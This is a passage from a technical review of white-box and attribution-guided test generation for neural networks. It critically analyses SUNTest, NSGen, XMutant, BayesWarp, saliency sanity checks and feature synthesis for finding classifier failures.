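*White-Box Test Input Generation for Enhancing Deep Neural Network Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) develops this approach into a full generator called SUNTest. Unlike DeepFault, which uses one activation threshold for all neurons, SUNTest sets a separate threshold for each. It divides the neuron's range of outputs on the training data into 1,000 intervals and averages the 100 that occur most often. It then scores the neurons of a late layer on the training images and treats the top 10% as suspicious.

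To test whether these neurons cause errors, Guo and colleagues reversed the signs of their weights and measured the error rate again. They tested eight networks on sets of images that were 20% to 100% adversarial, with ordinary images making up the rest. Reversing the signs for the top 10% of neurons reduced the error rate by 2.9 percentage points on average, 0.9 points more than with DeepFault's fixed threshold.

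This is an intervention, so it gives better evidence about causes than the counts do. But most of the reduction in error came from sets with many adversarial images, where the network starts out wrong on nearly everything and almost any disturbance can help. One network for house numbers had an error rate of 99.86% on purely adversarial images. Reversing 10% of the neurons lowered this to 97.02%, and reversing 60% lowered it to 86.30%, close to the 90% expected from random guessing among ten digits. With 80% ordinary images, reversing 10% of the neurons barely changed the error rate (27.18% before, 27.05% after), and reversing 60% raised it to 73.58%.

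The same pattern appeared in three classifiers of film reviews built on the language model BERT. Reversing 4% of the neurons lowered the error rate by 3.8 to 5.1 points when 60% of the reviews were adversarial, but by only 0.1 or 0.2 points on ordinary reviews. Guo and colleagues did not repeat the test with randomly chosen neurons, so it is unclear how much of the improvement depends on which neurons were reversed.

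To generate tests, SUNTest mutates each seed up to five times, with operations such as noise, blur, rotation and brightness changes. An image's fitness combines the summed output of a random 80% of the suspicious neurons with the image's distance from the failing images found so far, so that the search does not keep returning to the same failure. As printed, this distance compares only the total activity of the layer, so two images that activate different neurons to the same total would count as identical. An image that raises the fitness without causing a failure becomes the starting point for the next mutation. SUNTest also favours operations that have already produced new fault types, where a fault type is a pair such as "3 read as 5". Ten classes allow 90 such pairs, so this is a coarse way to count faults.

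The experiments compared SUNTest with three generators: DLFuzz and ADAPT, which are designed to increase neuron coverage, and RobOT, which uses measures of robustness. They used 200 seeds per run and six ways of choosing them.

| Baseline | Extra failures found by SUNTest | Extra fault types found by SUNTest |
|---|---|---|
| DLFuzz | 100.3 | 29.2 |
| ADAPT | 310.5 | 60.4 |
| RobOT | 117.1 | 80.9 |

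These averages don't isolate the effect of the suspicious neurons, because SUNTest also makes larger changes. It can rotate or shift the whole image, whereas the other three adjust pixel values. On a standard measure of distance from real images, SUNTest's digits scored 53.4 and DLFuzz's scored 3.7. The results also depended on the seeds. When all the generators started from the images the network was least certain about, DLFuzz found on average 130 more failures than SUNTest.

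SUNTest also takes a long time to set up. On the smallest digit network, it took 31 minutes to count the activations and another 11 to generate the tests, while ADAPT took 18 seconds. SUNTest found 633 failures and ADAPT found 197, but ADAPT could have run on many more seeds in those 42 minutes.

The best evidence about the neurons themselves comes from an ablation in which Guo and colleagues replaced one part of SUNTest at a time. They retrained the eight networks on the images from each version and measured the average gain in accuracy.

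| Version | Gain in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Full SUNTest | 13.06 |
| Suspicious neurons without the diversity term | 12.78 |
| Diversity term without the suspicious neurons | 12.74 |
| Random choice of mutation operations | 12.32 |
| Random neurons in place of suspicious ones | 11.45 |

When SUNTest targeted random neurons instead of suspicious ones, the gain was 1.61 points lower, and it found significantly fewer failures and fault types. Guo and colleagues conclude that the suspicious neurons are effective guides. But removing the suspicious neurons from the fitness function lowered the gain by only 0.32 points. Raising the activity of arbitrary neurons seems to be worse than targeting none, so the comparison with random neurons overstates how much the suspicious ones add. They probably help a little, but the diversity term achieves much the same result without them.

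### Describing the important neurons in words

NSGen, by Li Huang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Neuron Semantic-Guided Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks Fuzzing*, returns to neurons that contribute to the output and tries to take account of what they respond to. It first writes a short description of every neuron. For each one it collects the 15 images that activate it most, marks the regions responsible, and passes them to a captioning network trained on people's descriptions of 20,000 neurons. The chosen description $d$ for a set of image regions $X$ maximises

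$$\log p(d \mid X) - \log p(d)$$

The second term penalises phrases that would suit almost any neuron.

NSGen then mutates a seed. For both the seed and the mutant, it uses integrated gradients to find the neuron in each of five or ten layers that contributed most to the network's decision. It puts the descriptions of each image's neurons into a sentence of the form "a photo of [class] with [descriptions]". If the two sentences differ enough in meaning, as measured by a text encoder, it keeps the mutant as a test and as a new seed. In one case, a network recognised a bulbul, a kind of bird, through neurons described as "stick", "eye", "beak" and "head and stripes". When the image was blurred, the later neurons responded to a tail, an ear and black-and-white stripes, and the network classified the image as an indri, a kind of lemur.

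Li Huang and colleagues compared NSGen with 12 coverage criteria on three networks and four image datasets. Each run began with 1,000 seeds and ended after 10,000 rounds or six hours. NSGen produced 21.4% to 61.2% more failures than NLC, the layer-wise criterion they regard as the state of the art.

However, the class in the sentence is the network's own prediction, so the sentence changes whenever a mutation changes that prediction, even if the important neurons stay the same. NSGen can therefore select failures partly by looking at the output. Keeping every mutant whose predicted class differs from the seed's would also give a very high failure rate, without any analysis of neurons.

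Two ablations support this suspicion. One drops the descriptions and directly compares which neurons were important for the two images. The other uses the descriptions of all neurons in the chosen layers, not just the important ones. The table shows failures out of the total number of images kept.

| Network and dataset | NLC | NSGen | Important neurons, no descriptions | Descriptions of all neurons |
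|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 6,651 of 9,980 | 9,815 of 9,935 | 6,925 of 10,000 | 948 of 955 |
| MobileNet, flowers | 6,031 of 9,874 | 8,695 of 9,981 | 5,920 of 10,000 | 4,701 of 5,277 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 5,344 of 9,979 | 8,393 of 9,995 | 4,923 of 9,999 | 0 of 0 |
| ResNet50, CIFAR-100 | 7,505 of 10,000 | 9,653 of 9,999 | 7,345 of 10,000 | 1,000 of 1,008 |

With the important neurons alone, the generator found slightly fewer failures than NLC in three of the four cases. In the last column, the seed and the mutant should have the same neuron description, so their sentences should differ only in the predicted class. In the cases where this version kept any images, 89% to 99% of them were failures. So the predicted class may account for much of NSGen's advantage.

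Li Huang and colleagues interpret the same figures differently. They conclude that selecting critical neurons matters more than describing them, because removing the selection step reduced the number of failures found by more than removing the descriptions did. Their comparison is between the important neurons and all neurons. Using one random neuron per layer, and leaving the class out of the sentence, would be a better test of whether importance matters.

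### Whether one neuron carries one feature

The descriptions also assume that a neuron has one meaning. Li Huang and colleagues point out that several neurons often respond to the same concept, so they compare meanings instead of counting neurons. Their method has a harder time with a single neuron that responds to several concepts. If a neuron responds strongly to beaks and more weakly to car bonnets, its 15 top images may show only beaks, and the description will be misleading whenever a car activates the neuron.

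One check of the captions used output neurons, whose correct description is the class name. For ImageNet, the similarity between caption and class name was 0.72 with one text encoder and 0.27 with another, where 1 is a perfect match. Without the similarity of unrelated phrases for comparison, it is hard to judge from these values how accurate the captions are.

DeepImportance makes the looser assumption that different ranges of a neuron's output correspond to different features. One neuron could then represent several features, but Gerasimou and colleagues did not check whether the images in each cluster had anything in common. SUNTest assigns no meanings to neurons. It adds up the outputs of a changing group of suspicious neurons, so a high total may come from one very active neuron or many moderately active ones.

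Another option is to stop using single neurons as the unit, as Xiaowei Huang and colleagues had recommended in their survey. *Weight-based Semantic Testing Approach for Deep Neural Networks* (Alshareef, Berthier and colleagues, 2023), which Huang co-authored, uses directions across many neurons instead. The method extracts the main directions in which the activations of a few layers vary, using standard techniques such as principal component analysis. It treats each direction as a feature and divides its range into intervals.

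A Bayesian network, a model of how the probabilities of these intervals depend on each other from layer to layer, then stands in for the neural network. Alshareef and colleagues perturb one feature at a time and measure how far the probabilities in this model shift. The larger the shift, the larger the feature's weight $w_f$, and the weights add up to 1. Coverage is

$$\sum_f w_f \cdot \frac{\text{intervals of } f \text{ that the tests exercise}}{\text{all intervals of } f}$$

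where an interval counts once its probability under the test set reaches a small threshold. The earlier, unweighted criterion, which was the baseline, gives every feature the same weight.

Unlike DeepImportance, this method includes a test generator. It looks for intervals that the tests have not yet exercised, prioritises those of features with high weights, and uses concolic testing to reach them. Concolic testing alternates between running the network on a real input and analysing the network's equations to work out which new input would reach the target interval.

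Alshareef and colleagues report higher coverage than with the unweighted criterion, but the two percentages are not comparable. Suppose two features have weights 0.8 and 0.2 and five intervals each, and the tests exercise all five intervals of the first feature and one of the second. Weighted coverage is $0.8 + 0.2 \times \tfrac{1}{5} = 84\%$, while unweighted coverage of the same tests is 60%. The number of adversarial examples the generator finds is a better indication, and by that measure the weighted version was only as effective as the old one. The weights also describe the Bayesian network, which is a simplified model, and a feature that strongly affects its probabilities may not influence the neural network's answers as strongly.

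## Changing the parts of an input that drive the decision

A tester can change pixels and words directly, and so can easily turn an attribution into a mutation by changing the parts with the highest scores. To test a neuron, which the tester can't set directly, the tester has to search for an input that activates it.

### Pixels, words and loan applicants

Researchers tried this in three quite different settings in 2018. Gopinath, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Symbolic Execution for Deep Neural Networks*, borrowed a technique from ordinary software testing. Symbolic execution follows a program along one path, records the conditions that lead down it, and asks a solver for inputs that meet or break those conditions. A network has no branches in the usual sense, but each ReLU neuron behaves like an if-statement, since it passes on a positive sum and otherwise returns zero. For a given image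 some neurons are on and others are off. As long as that pattern stays the same, the score of class $c$ is a linear function of the pixels:

$$y_c = b_c + \sum_j C_{c,j}\,x_j$$

The coefficient $C_{c,j}$ is calculated by multiplying the weights along each route from pixel $j$ to class $c$ through active neurons, then adding up the products. The tool, DeepCheck, ranks pixels by this coefficient, by its absolute value, or by the coefficient times the pixel's value. It then treats one pixel as an unknown and uses the solver to look for a value that changes the network's answer while keeping the same neurons active.

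Gopinath and colleagues tried this on ten digit images, one per class. In each image, between one and 47 of the 784 pixels could individually change the answer. When they ranked pixels by coefficient times value, a vulnerable pixel always appeared in the top 21. With the plain coefficient they had to go as far as the 169th pixel, and with its absolute value the 254th. The images of a 2, a 3 and a 6 had only one vulnerable pixel each, which the best ranking put in 19th, 21st and 2nd place. Finding that one pixel by trying pixels in random order would take about 390 attempts on average.

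Changing the two highest-ranked pixels was enough to change the answer in seven of the ten images, but in five of those seven, changing just one of the two was enough.

In the image of a 4, the top 30% of the best ranking missed two of the six vulnerable pixels, while the top 30% by absolute coefficient contained all six. This is probably because multiplying by the pixel's value favours bright strokes over dark background.

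DeepCheck's coefficients are faithful by construction because they describe the network exactly while the same neurons stay on. But the network had only ten neurons per layer and 92% accuracy, and the tests changed single pixels, so they don't show how the network would handle unfamiliar handwriting.

In *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018) used integrated gradients to score the words in questions that people had asked about images and tables. The systems answering these questions relied heavily on generic words such as "what", "how" and "many". They then built harmless phrases from high-scoring words, such as "in not a lot of words", and attached them to every question. As a control, they built phrases from low-scoring words, such as "tell me" or "do you know". The table gives the accuracy that remained when they combined all the phrases of one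 type.

| System | Original accuracy | Phrases of high-scoring words | Phrases of low-scoring words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about images | 61.1% | 19% | 46.9% |
| Questions about tables | 33.5% | 3.3% | 27.1% |

The experiment on tables used more attack phrases than control phrases, which exaggerates the difference between the two groups. But even the weakest attack phrase lowered accuracy to 23.5%, while the strongest control phrase lowered it only to 29.5%. This control is better than most in the field because it holds the type of mutation fixed and varies only the attribution, so it supports both the accuracy of the scores and their usefulness for finding failures. The phrases also leave the correct answer unchanged, so the label borrowed from the original input remains correct. However, people wrote the phrases by hand after studying the scores, so the explanation guided a human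 tester and not a generator.

The same scores helped explain why some existing attacks failed. Jia and Liang's earlier method adds a misleading sentence to a paragraph and checks whether a reading-comprehension system still answers correctly. In 1,000 such cases, the attack worked 37% of the time when the added sentence lacked a high-scoring noun or adjective from the question, and 60% of the time otherwise. A generator could therefore keep the question words that the system relies on in the sentences it adds.

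The third setting was discrimination. *Automated Test Generation to Detect Individual Discrimination in AI Models* (Agarwal, Lohia and colleagues, 2018) looked for pairs of people who differ only in a protected attribute, such as gender or age, but receive different decisions. The oracle only compares the two decisions, so it doesn't need a correct label.

To find such pairs, they used LIME, a method that tries many variations of one input and fits a simple model to the resulting decisions. They turned LIME's output into a decision tree and treated the branch that applies to a person like a path through a program. Suppose the branch for a rejected loan applicant is "savings below 500 and less than two years in the job". The generator negates one condition, for instance to "at least two years in the job", and a solver produces a new applicant who meets the new set of conditions. When the generator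 finds an applicant who suffers discrimination, it negates only conditions that LIME rates as unimportant, so that the next applicant probably suffers it too.

On twelve benchmarks with up to 1,000 tests each, an average of 30.3% of these tests revealed discrimination, compared with 6.4% for THEMIS, which generates people at random. Part of the gain came from taking seeds from the training data. When tests were generated without explanations on four benchmarks, 25% of those with seeds from the training data revealed discrimination, compared with 12% of those with random seeds.

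Most of the other discoveries were variations on earlier ones. For race in one census dataset, the generator derived 999 people from a single person who suffered discrimination, and 608 of them also suffered it. A tester might count all of these cases as one fault.

All the models were logistic regressions, which add up weighted attributes and compare the total with a threshold. If changing gender shifts an applicant's total by 0.3, the model discriminates against exactly those applicants whose totals cross the threshold when shifted by that amount. Anyone with the weights could list these applicants without needing an explanation of the model's decisions. Agarwal and colleagues point out that their method doesn't require seeing inside the model and would therefore also apply to neural networks, but they did not try it on one.

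### How XMutant mutates an input

XMutant, by Chen and colleagues, builds attribution into a complete generator of functional tests. It works on a description of the input (words, the curves of a digit, or the course of a road), so that each change produces something a person could have written or built. Each round has five steps:

1. Run the system on the current input, and stop if it fails.
2. Convert the input into its description.
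3. Compute an attribution for the system's output.
4. Pick one element of the description at random, with higher odds for elements with higher scores, and decide how to change it.
5. Convert the changed description back into an input and start again.

XMutant keeps every mutation, even one that makes the system more confident in the right answer. Chen and colleagues deliberately left out any measure of progress so that their results would reflect only the attribution.

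For film reviews, the system under test decides whether a review is positive or negative, and the elements are words. XMutant either replaces a word with a synonym or adds a synonym beside it, turning "promptly" into "promptly and quickly". LIME and integrated gradients show whether a word supports or opposes the current answer. With these methods, XMutant adds synonyms only to opposing words, which strengthens the evidence for the other answer. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, shows only how sensitive the answer is to each word, so XMutant adds synonyms whether the word supports or opposes the current answer.

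For digits, the elements are the control points of the curves that make up the strokes. The attribution is a heatmap $H$, with a brightness between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and XMutant has to turn it into one weight per control point. It assigns each pixel to a control point, in effect the nearest one, and computes for control point $k$

$$w_k = \sum_i \frac{H[p_i]}{d_i}$$

where $p_i$ runs over the pixels assigned to $k$ and $d_i$ is the distance from the control point, or 1 if the distance is smaller than that. Suppose control point A has two bright pixels, one of 0.8 at distance 1 and one of 0.6 at distance 2. Its weight is $0.8/1 + 0.6/2 = 1.1$. If control point B has a single pixel of 0.5 at distance 1, its weight is 0.5. XMutant picks A with a probability of $1.1/1.6$, about 69%, while random selection would pick it half the time. Because the formula adds up pixels and does not average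 them, a control point with a large area around it can get a high weight even if nothing in that area is very bright.

XMutant then moves the chosen point towards the centre of brightness of its pixels:

$$c_k = \frac{\sum_i H[p_i]\,p_i}{\sum_i H[p_i]}$$

If A is at $(0,0)$ and its two pixels are at $(1,0)$ and $(0,2)$, the centre is at about $(0.57, 0.86)$, and A moves a random distance of up to 1.2 units in that direction. Chen and colleagues also tried random directions and a simpler weight, the average brightness in a 3-by-3 square around each control point.

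In the driving version, a neural network steers a simulated car, and a failure occurs when the car leaves the road. XMutant changes the road by moving control points along its centre. It computes a heatmap for each camera frame and measures how much consecutive heatmaps differ. It gives most weight to the stretch of road where they change fastest, since earlier work had linked rapid change to poor driving. The heatmaps therefore serve more as a warning of poor driving than as an explanation of any single decision. To choose a direction, XMutant compares the left and right halves of the heatmaps and shifts the road towards the brighter side. Variants shift it towards the darker side or a random side.

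### What the guidance gained

The baseline was DeepJanus, an earlier generator by Riccio and Tonella, which in this comparison picked elements and directions at random. Both generators made changes of the same size. Chen and colleagues removed the seeds on which the systems already failed, leaving 174 reviews, 1,977 digits and 55 roads. The table shows the percentage of seeds that each generator turned into a failure, using the best attribution method for each task.

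| Task | Full budget (rounds) | XMutant and DeepJanus at half the budget | Gain | XMutant and DeepJanus at the full budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 100 | 64% and 21% | 208% | 76% and 32% |
| Digits | 1,000 | 97% and 43% | 125% | 99% and 70% |
| Driving | 40 | 95% and 75% | 27% | 95% and 95% |

Chen and colleagues emphasise the gains at half the budget. By the end of the driving experiment, both generators had made the car leave 52 of the 55 roads, so the guidance produced failures sooner but did not increase their number.

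A round of XMutant also takes longer than a baseline round because it computes an attribution. This added 16 to 19% to the time for driving, where the simulation itself is slow, and 52 to 87% for digits. For film reviews, it added 35% with SmoothGrad and 147% with integrated gradients. With LIME, a round took about 238 times as long as a baseline round, so one guided mutation took longer than two complete runs of the baseline.

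Chen and colleagues combine speed and computational overhead in one number, but they compute it at or near the point in the run that most favours XMutant. A simpler check is to compare both generators after the same amount of time. The next table does this with their figures, rounding the baseline's time up to the next reported point.

| Task and attribution method | XMutant | DeepJanus in the same time |
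|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, integrated gradients | 57% after 40 rounds | 32% after 100 rounds |
| Film reviews, SmoothGrad | 49% after 70 rounds | 32% after 100 rounds |
| Digits, SmoothGrad | 77% after 200 rounds | 35% after 400 rounds |
| Driving, Grad-CAM++ | 95% after 20 rounds | 84% after 25 rounds |

Grad-CAM++ derives a coarse heatmap from the last convolutional layer of an image network. The advantage remains in all four rows and is large for film reviews and digits.

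No attribution method was best on every task. For film reviews, integrated gradients and LIME each turned about 76% of seeds into failures. SmoothGrad turned about 55% into failures, presumably because it cannot separate supporting words from opposing ones. For digits, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM++ reached 99% and integrated gradients reached 92%. For driving, Grad-CAM++ was the fastest.

In the digit experiment, nearly all of XMutant's benefit came from the direction in which it moved control points. When it used the heatmap to choose the control point but moved that point in a random direction, XMutant turned 21 to 27% of seeds into failures after 200 rounds, compared with 60 to 77% when it moved points towards the bright centre. The baseline reached 15% after 200 rounds, but would have reached between 26% and 35% given the same time as XMutant. Choosing where to mutate therefore did not make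 up for the extra time it took.

This makes the result harder to interpret. Random steps partly cancel out, while steps towards a bright centre keep roughly the same direction and so deform the digit faster. The heatmap may be informative about the network, or it may just supply a consistent direction. Chen and colleagues' configurations don't include a control that would distinguish these possibilities, such as moving each point towards the centre of the nearby ink without using a network.

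In the driving experiment, direction hardly mattered. After 20 rounds with Grad-CAM++, shifting the road towards the brighter side had produced failures on 95% of roads, compared with 93% for the darker side and 95% for a random side. The choice of location seems to have helped. Chen and colleagues measured the steering on the affected stretch before and after 6,622 mutations for each technique. The baseline's mutations left the steering about the same on average, while XMutant's tended to make it worse, even when the direction was random.

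### Whether people still see the same digit

Chen and colleagues tested whether deforming the strokes a network relies on also makes a digit unrecognisable to people. They asked ten participants to identify the digits in a sample of misclassified images, or to mark them as unrecognisable. After about 300 rounds, participants recognised a digit in about 90% of XMutant's images and the seed's digit in about 70%. Both figures were lower for DeepJanus and kept falling with more rounds.

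Guidance therefore improved validity in this case, probably because the guided generator needed fewer changes to cause a failure. But with a label preservation rate of 70%, about three in ten of the reported failures may not be failures. In most of those images, people saw a different digit from the original, and the network may have predicted the digit they saw. Correcting for this would lower the share of seeds that became failures from 99% to roughly 70%.

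An automatic validator accepted about 95% of XMutant's digits, but it checks only whether an image resembles the training data, not whether its label is correct. A language model judged at least 89% of the changed film reviews to be meaningful and more than 75% to have kept their original sentiment. DeepJanus scored slightly higher than XMutant on sentiment.

The driving experiment avoids the label problem because leaving the road is a failure whatever the road looks like. Its validity rules require the road to have separate start and end points, fit inside a fixed-size square and not cross itself. They don't limit how sharply a mutated road may bend, so some failures could come from bends that a good driver would also fail to follow.

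Chen and colleagues also ran three generators that alter pixels directly, including DeepXplore, on the same digit seeds. In this comparison, XMutant turned 74% of the seeds into failures, while DLFuzz, the best of the three, turned 60%. XMutant's images also lay closer to real digits in the feature space of a separate image network.

### Limiting the search to high-scoring regions

BayesWarp, a Bayesian-guided generator that Duan and colleagues posted in June 2026, makes more limited use of attribution, only to decide where to mutate an image. It computes one heatmap per seed with Grad-CAM, integrated gradients or SmoothGrad, then draws boxes around the brightest 10% of pixels. The boxes may cover up to 60% of the image, and all mutations stay inside them. After each attempted mutation, BayesWarp updates a statistical model of how the network's confidence responds. It uses this model to choose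 the next mutation, favoring those that look promising or whose effect is still uncertain.

BayesWarp's mutations are coarse. It lays a grid over the region and adds one value to all the pixels around each cell, with smooth transitions between cells. For digits, the grid has a single cell, so the generator can only make the whole region brighter or darker, apart from occasional random noise.

BayesWarp with SmoothGrad found about 5,265 failures on one CIFAR-10 network, and NSGen, the generator that describes neurons in words, found about 4,090. When Duan and colleagues dropped the heatmap and mutated the whole image, failures fell by 40 to 53% across six networks, and the images drifted further from real ones. When they kept the heatmap but replaced the statistical model with random sampling, failures fell by 95%. The 95% figure deserves some caution because the remaining count for all six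 networks is exactly 5% of the full version's count, to the decimal place printed, which would be a strange coincidence for measured averages.

The comparison with the whole image varies both the location and the size of the mutation. Mutating boxes of the same size in random places would show whether location matters, but Duan and colleagues did not test this. They also count any change in the network's answer as a failure. As a partial check that the original label still applies, they used a separate image model to compare each failing image with its seed. Of BayesWarp's failures, 71% scored at least 0.8 for similarity, where 1 is identical. This share is higher than for the other generators, but a mutation can change the correct label even when the two images are similar.

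### Heatmaps that do not depend on the network

Both generators assume that a heatmap contains information about the network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two tests of this assumption. One replaces the trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and compares the heatmaps before and after. The other trains a second network on the same images with shuffled labels, which it can only memorise, and compares its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. If the heatmaps are the same in either test, they cannot explain what the network has learned.

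Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed this test. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed because its heatmaps hardly changed even when every weight was random. Adebayo and colleagues compare the method to an edge detector, which outlines the object in a picture without using a network. An outlined object looks like a plausible explanation, so visual inspection doesn't reveal the problem.

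Once the network's top layers were random, the signs of the integrated gradients scores were unrelated to the original signs, but their sizes still outlined the object. A linear network with a black baseline shows why. In that case, integrated gradients multiplies each pixel's gradient by its value, so the sizes of the scores still depend on the image even when the gradients are random.

| | Background 1 | Background 2 | Stroke 1 | Stroke 2 |
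|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel value | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient, trained network | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| Score, trained network | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| Gradient, random network | −0.4 | 0.7 | −0.3 | 0.5 |
| Score, random network | 0 | 0 | −0.3 | 0.5 |

The two networks disagree completely, but both sets of scores highlight the two stroke pixels because the background is zero. A generator that uses only the size of the scores would mutate the strokes whichever network it was testing. Adebayo and colleagues found this effect especially strong for handwritten digits, which are mostly background.

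*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reviews these tests and notes that only two methods fully passed and that the numerical comparisons sometimes contradicted the visual impression.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) object in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the choice of images may have caused some of the failures. The digit is the only object in a standard digit image, so a correct heatmap of a trained network should highlight it. A random network may respond to the digit too, because nothing else is there. The two heatmaps would then look alike even if the method worked perfectly.

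They therefore built images with something irrelevant in them. In one experiment, each image contained a digit and either a rectangle or a circle. One network learned to name the digit, another to name the shape, and both reached 99% accuracy. Guided backpropagation highlighted the digit for the first network and the shape for the second, and neither heatmap resembled that of a random network. The same happened with pairs of photographs, such as an espresso next to a baboon, when only the espresso determined the label. Plain gradients did equally well, so Yona and Greenfeld see no reason in these tests to prefer either method. They accept that a heatmap must depend on the network, but consider this too weak a requirement to rank methods by. Their evidence is mainly example heatmaps judged by eye, which Adebayo and colleagues had warned against, although here the correct answer was known in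 advance.

Plain digit images are a poor test of whether attribution helps a generator, since almost any heatmap will highlight the ink. XMutant's most striking gains were on such images. A direct check would be to run XMutant with heatmaps from an untrained copy of the network. If it found failures just as fast, the gains would not depend on what the network had learned.

### Whether the guide has to be faithful

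Chen and colleagues accept that their heatmaps may be inaccurate, but argue that XMutant needs only a hint that raises the odds of a failure, and that trial-and-error search tolerates bad hints. This is reasonable up to a point, because the generator runs the system on every input it produces. A misleading heatmap can therefore waste time, but it cannot make the generator report a wrong answer that the system did not give.

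Their results also show no simple link between a method's faithfulness and its usefulness. Integrated gradients had a mixed record in the randomisation tests. For digits, it was the least useful method when it set the direction of movement, but the most useful when the direction was random. It was also the most practical choice for film reviews.

If attribution doesn't need to be faithful, though, it should be compared with simpler guides that don't use the network. An edge detector, for example, would also direct mutations to the strokes of a digit. Neither XMutant nor BayesWarp has been compared with such a guide. The clearest evidence that the scores themselves made the difference is still the work on questions about images and tables, in which Mudrakarta and colleagues compared phrases that differed mainly in their words' attribution scores.

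Faithfulness matters more when a tester wants to learn from the failures. A tester who relies on an unfaithful heatmap to diagnose the network may collect new training images to fix a problem the network doesn't have.

Some networks fail because they ignore part of the input. Mudrakarta and colleagues tested a system that answers questions about images. It correctly answered "very" when asked how symmetrical the white bricks on a building were, but gave the same answer when asked how spherical they were, because the adjective had almost no influence on it. They then replaced the subject of many questions with unrelated nouns that consistently had low attribution scores, such as "tweet" or "copyrights". The system gave the same answer as before to 75.6% of the questions it had originally answered correctly. A generator that changes only high-scoring parts would never produce these tests. It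 has to change low-scoring parts that ought to matter and look for answers that stay the same, which works only if a low score means that the network is not using the word. It also needs an oracle that can tell when the answer should have changed.

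## Building test images from features the network responds to

A generator that mutates the high-scoring parts of a seed image can only change what the image already contains. Suppose a classifier mistakes grey whales for great white sharks whenever there is a baseball in the picture. An ordinary whale photograph has no baseball for a heatmap to highlight, and blurring or rotating the photograph won't add one. Even a test set with thousands of whales and thousands of baseballs won't reveal the fault if no image contains both.

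Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) argue in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* that explanations based on a dataset can describe only how a network handles the features in that dataset, and that a tester who has the data could just run the network on it and look at the mistakes. Feature synthesis instead starts from a neuron, a feature or an output and constructs an image that activates it, which may show the tester something that nobody thought to include in the dataset.

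### Activation maximisation

The basic technique is activation maximisation. Let $f_\ell(x)$ be the list of activations in layer $\ell$ for an image $x$, and let $v$ be the direction of the chosen feature. The strength of the feature is $f_v(x) = f_\ell(x)\cdot v$, which for a single neuron is just that neuron's output. Activation maximisation looks for the image

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \big[\,f_v(x) - \lambda R(x)\,\big]$$

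where the regulariser $R$ penalises unnatural images and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. The search usually starts from random noise and uses gradient ascent, as DeepXplore does when it tries to activate a neuron.

Without the regulariser, the result looks like noise. A made-up neuron shows one reason. It adds up the pixels of a 100-by-100 image, each multiplied by a weight of +0.01 or −0.01. The weights are all positive in one 20-by-20 block, the shape the neuron has learned to detect, and have irregular signs everywhere else. Starting from a plain grey image, the search could brighten the block by 0.5, which raises the output by $400 \times 0.01 \times 0.5 = 2$. It could instead shift every pixel by 0.1 in the direction of its weight, which raises the output by $10{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.1 = 10$. The second image activates the neuron far more, but a person sees only faint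 speckle.

A common regulariser is total variation, the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. It is about 1,900 for the speckle and 40 for the bright block. Subtracting it with a weight of $\lambda = 0.01$ lowers the speckle's score to about −9 and the block's to 1.6, so the block scores higher.

In *Feature Visualization* (2017), Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert suspect that the network's architecture adds to the noise, because layers that skip or merge pixels leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient. They acknowledge that nobody fully understands the effect. Penalties like total variation reduce the noise but also suppress genuine edges. The paper describes two other remedies. One is to shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly before every step, so that only patterns that survive such changes build up. The other is to search only among images that a generative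 network can produce. This gives the most realistic results but makes it hard to tell which details the tested network responds to and which the generator added. For example, a generator trained on photographs will put red stitching on nearly every baseball, whether or not the tested network needs it.

### A baseball on a whale

The example of the whale and the baseball is real and comes from *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) ran a million training images through a classifier and recorded the activations at one random position in each image. They arranged the activations on a plane with similar ones close together, divided the plane into a grid and averaged the activations in each cell. They then used activation maximisation to turn each average into a picture, and a gradient calculation to estimate which answers that average supported.

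To compare two classes, Carter and colleagues sorted these pictures by how much more each supported one class than the other. One picture that favoured "great white shark" over "grey whale" looked as much like the red stitching on a baseball as like a shark's white teeth and pink inner mouth. The researchers inferred that the network used one detector for both.

If the network uses the same detector for stitching and teeth, pasting a baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale should push the answer towards "great white shark". It would count against this hypothesis if the answer stayed the same. It would also count against it if a patch of random noise worked equally well, since the baseball might then only be hiding part of the whale.

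Pasting a small baseball into the picture of the whale changed the network's answer to "great white shark", and pasting in a larger one changed it to "baseball". The second answer is hardly a failure, since the picture does contain a baseball. Researchers call this kind of edit a copy-and-paste test. It requires less of the oracle than most mutations do, because "great white shark" is wrong whether the expected answer is the whale or the baseball.

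Carter and colleagues then tried ten patches for each pair of classes on 1,000 training images. The network gave the intended wrong answer on about two in five images, or one in two when they chose the best corner and size for the patch. The patches exposed different kinds of fault. Pasting noodles onto a frying pan could make the network classify it as a wok, though less reliably than in the other examples. Carter and colleagues suspect that the training photographs showed noodles more often in woks. A developer could address that by adding photographs of noodles in frying pans, but it is less obvious how to make the network distinguish stitching from teeth.

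People found these cases by browsing, and not every pair of classes produced one. All the tests used a single network. An atlas shows only activations that occur in the sampled images. Baseballs and whales were both in the data, so the atlas helped people find a new combination of known things.

### Training a patch to cause the mistake

An atlas leaves it to a person to spot the suspicious picture. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, instead search directly for a patch that causes a chosen mistake. They use a generative network called BigGAN to draw the patch, and adjust the numbers in one of BigGAN's internal layers by an amount $\delta$. In slightly simplified notation, the search minimises

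$$\mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\Big[-\log C_{\text{target}}\big(A(x,\delta,t,l)\big) + R\Big]$$

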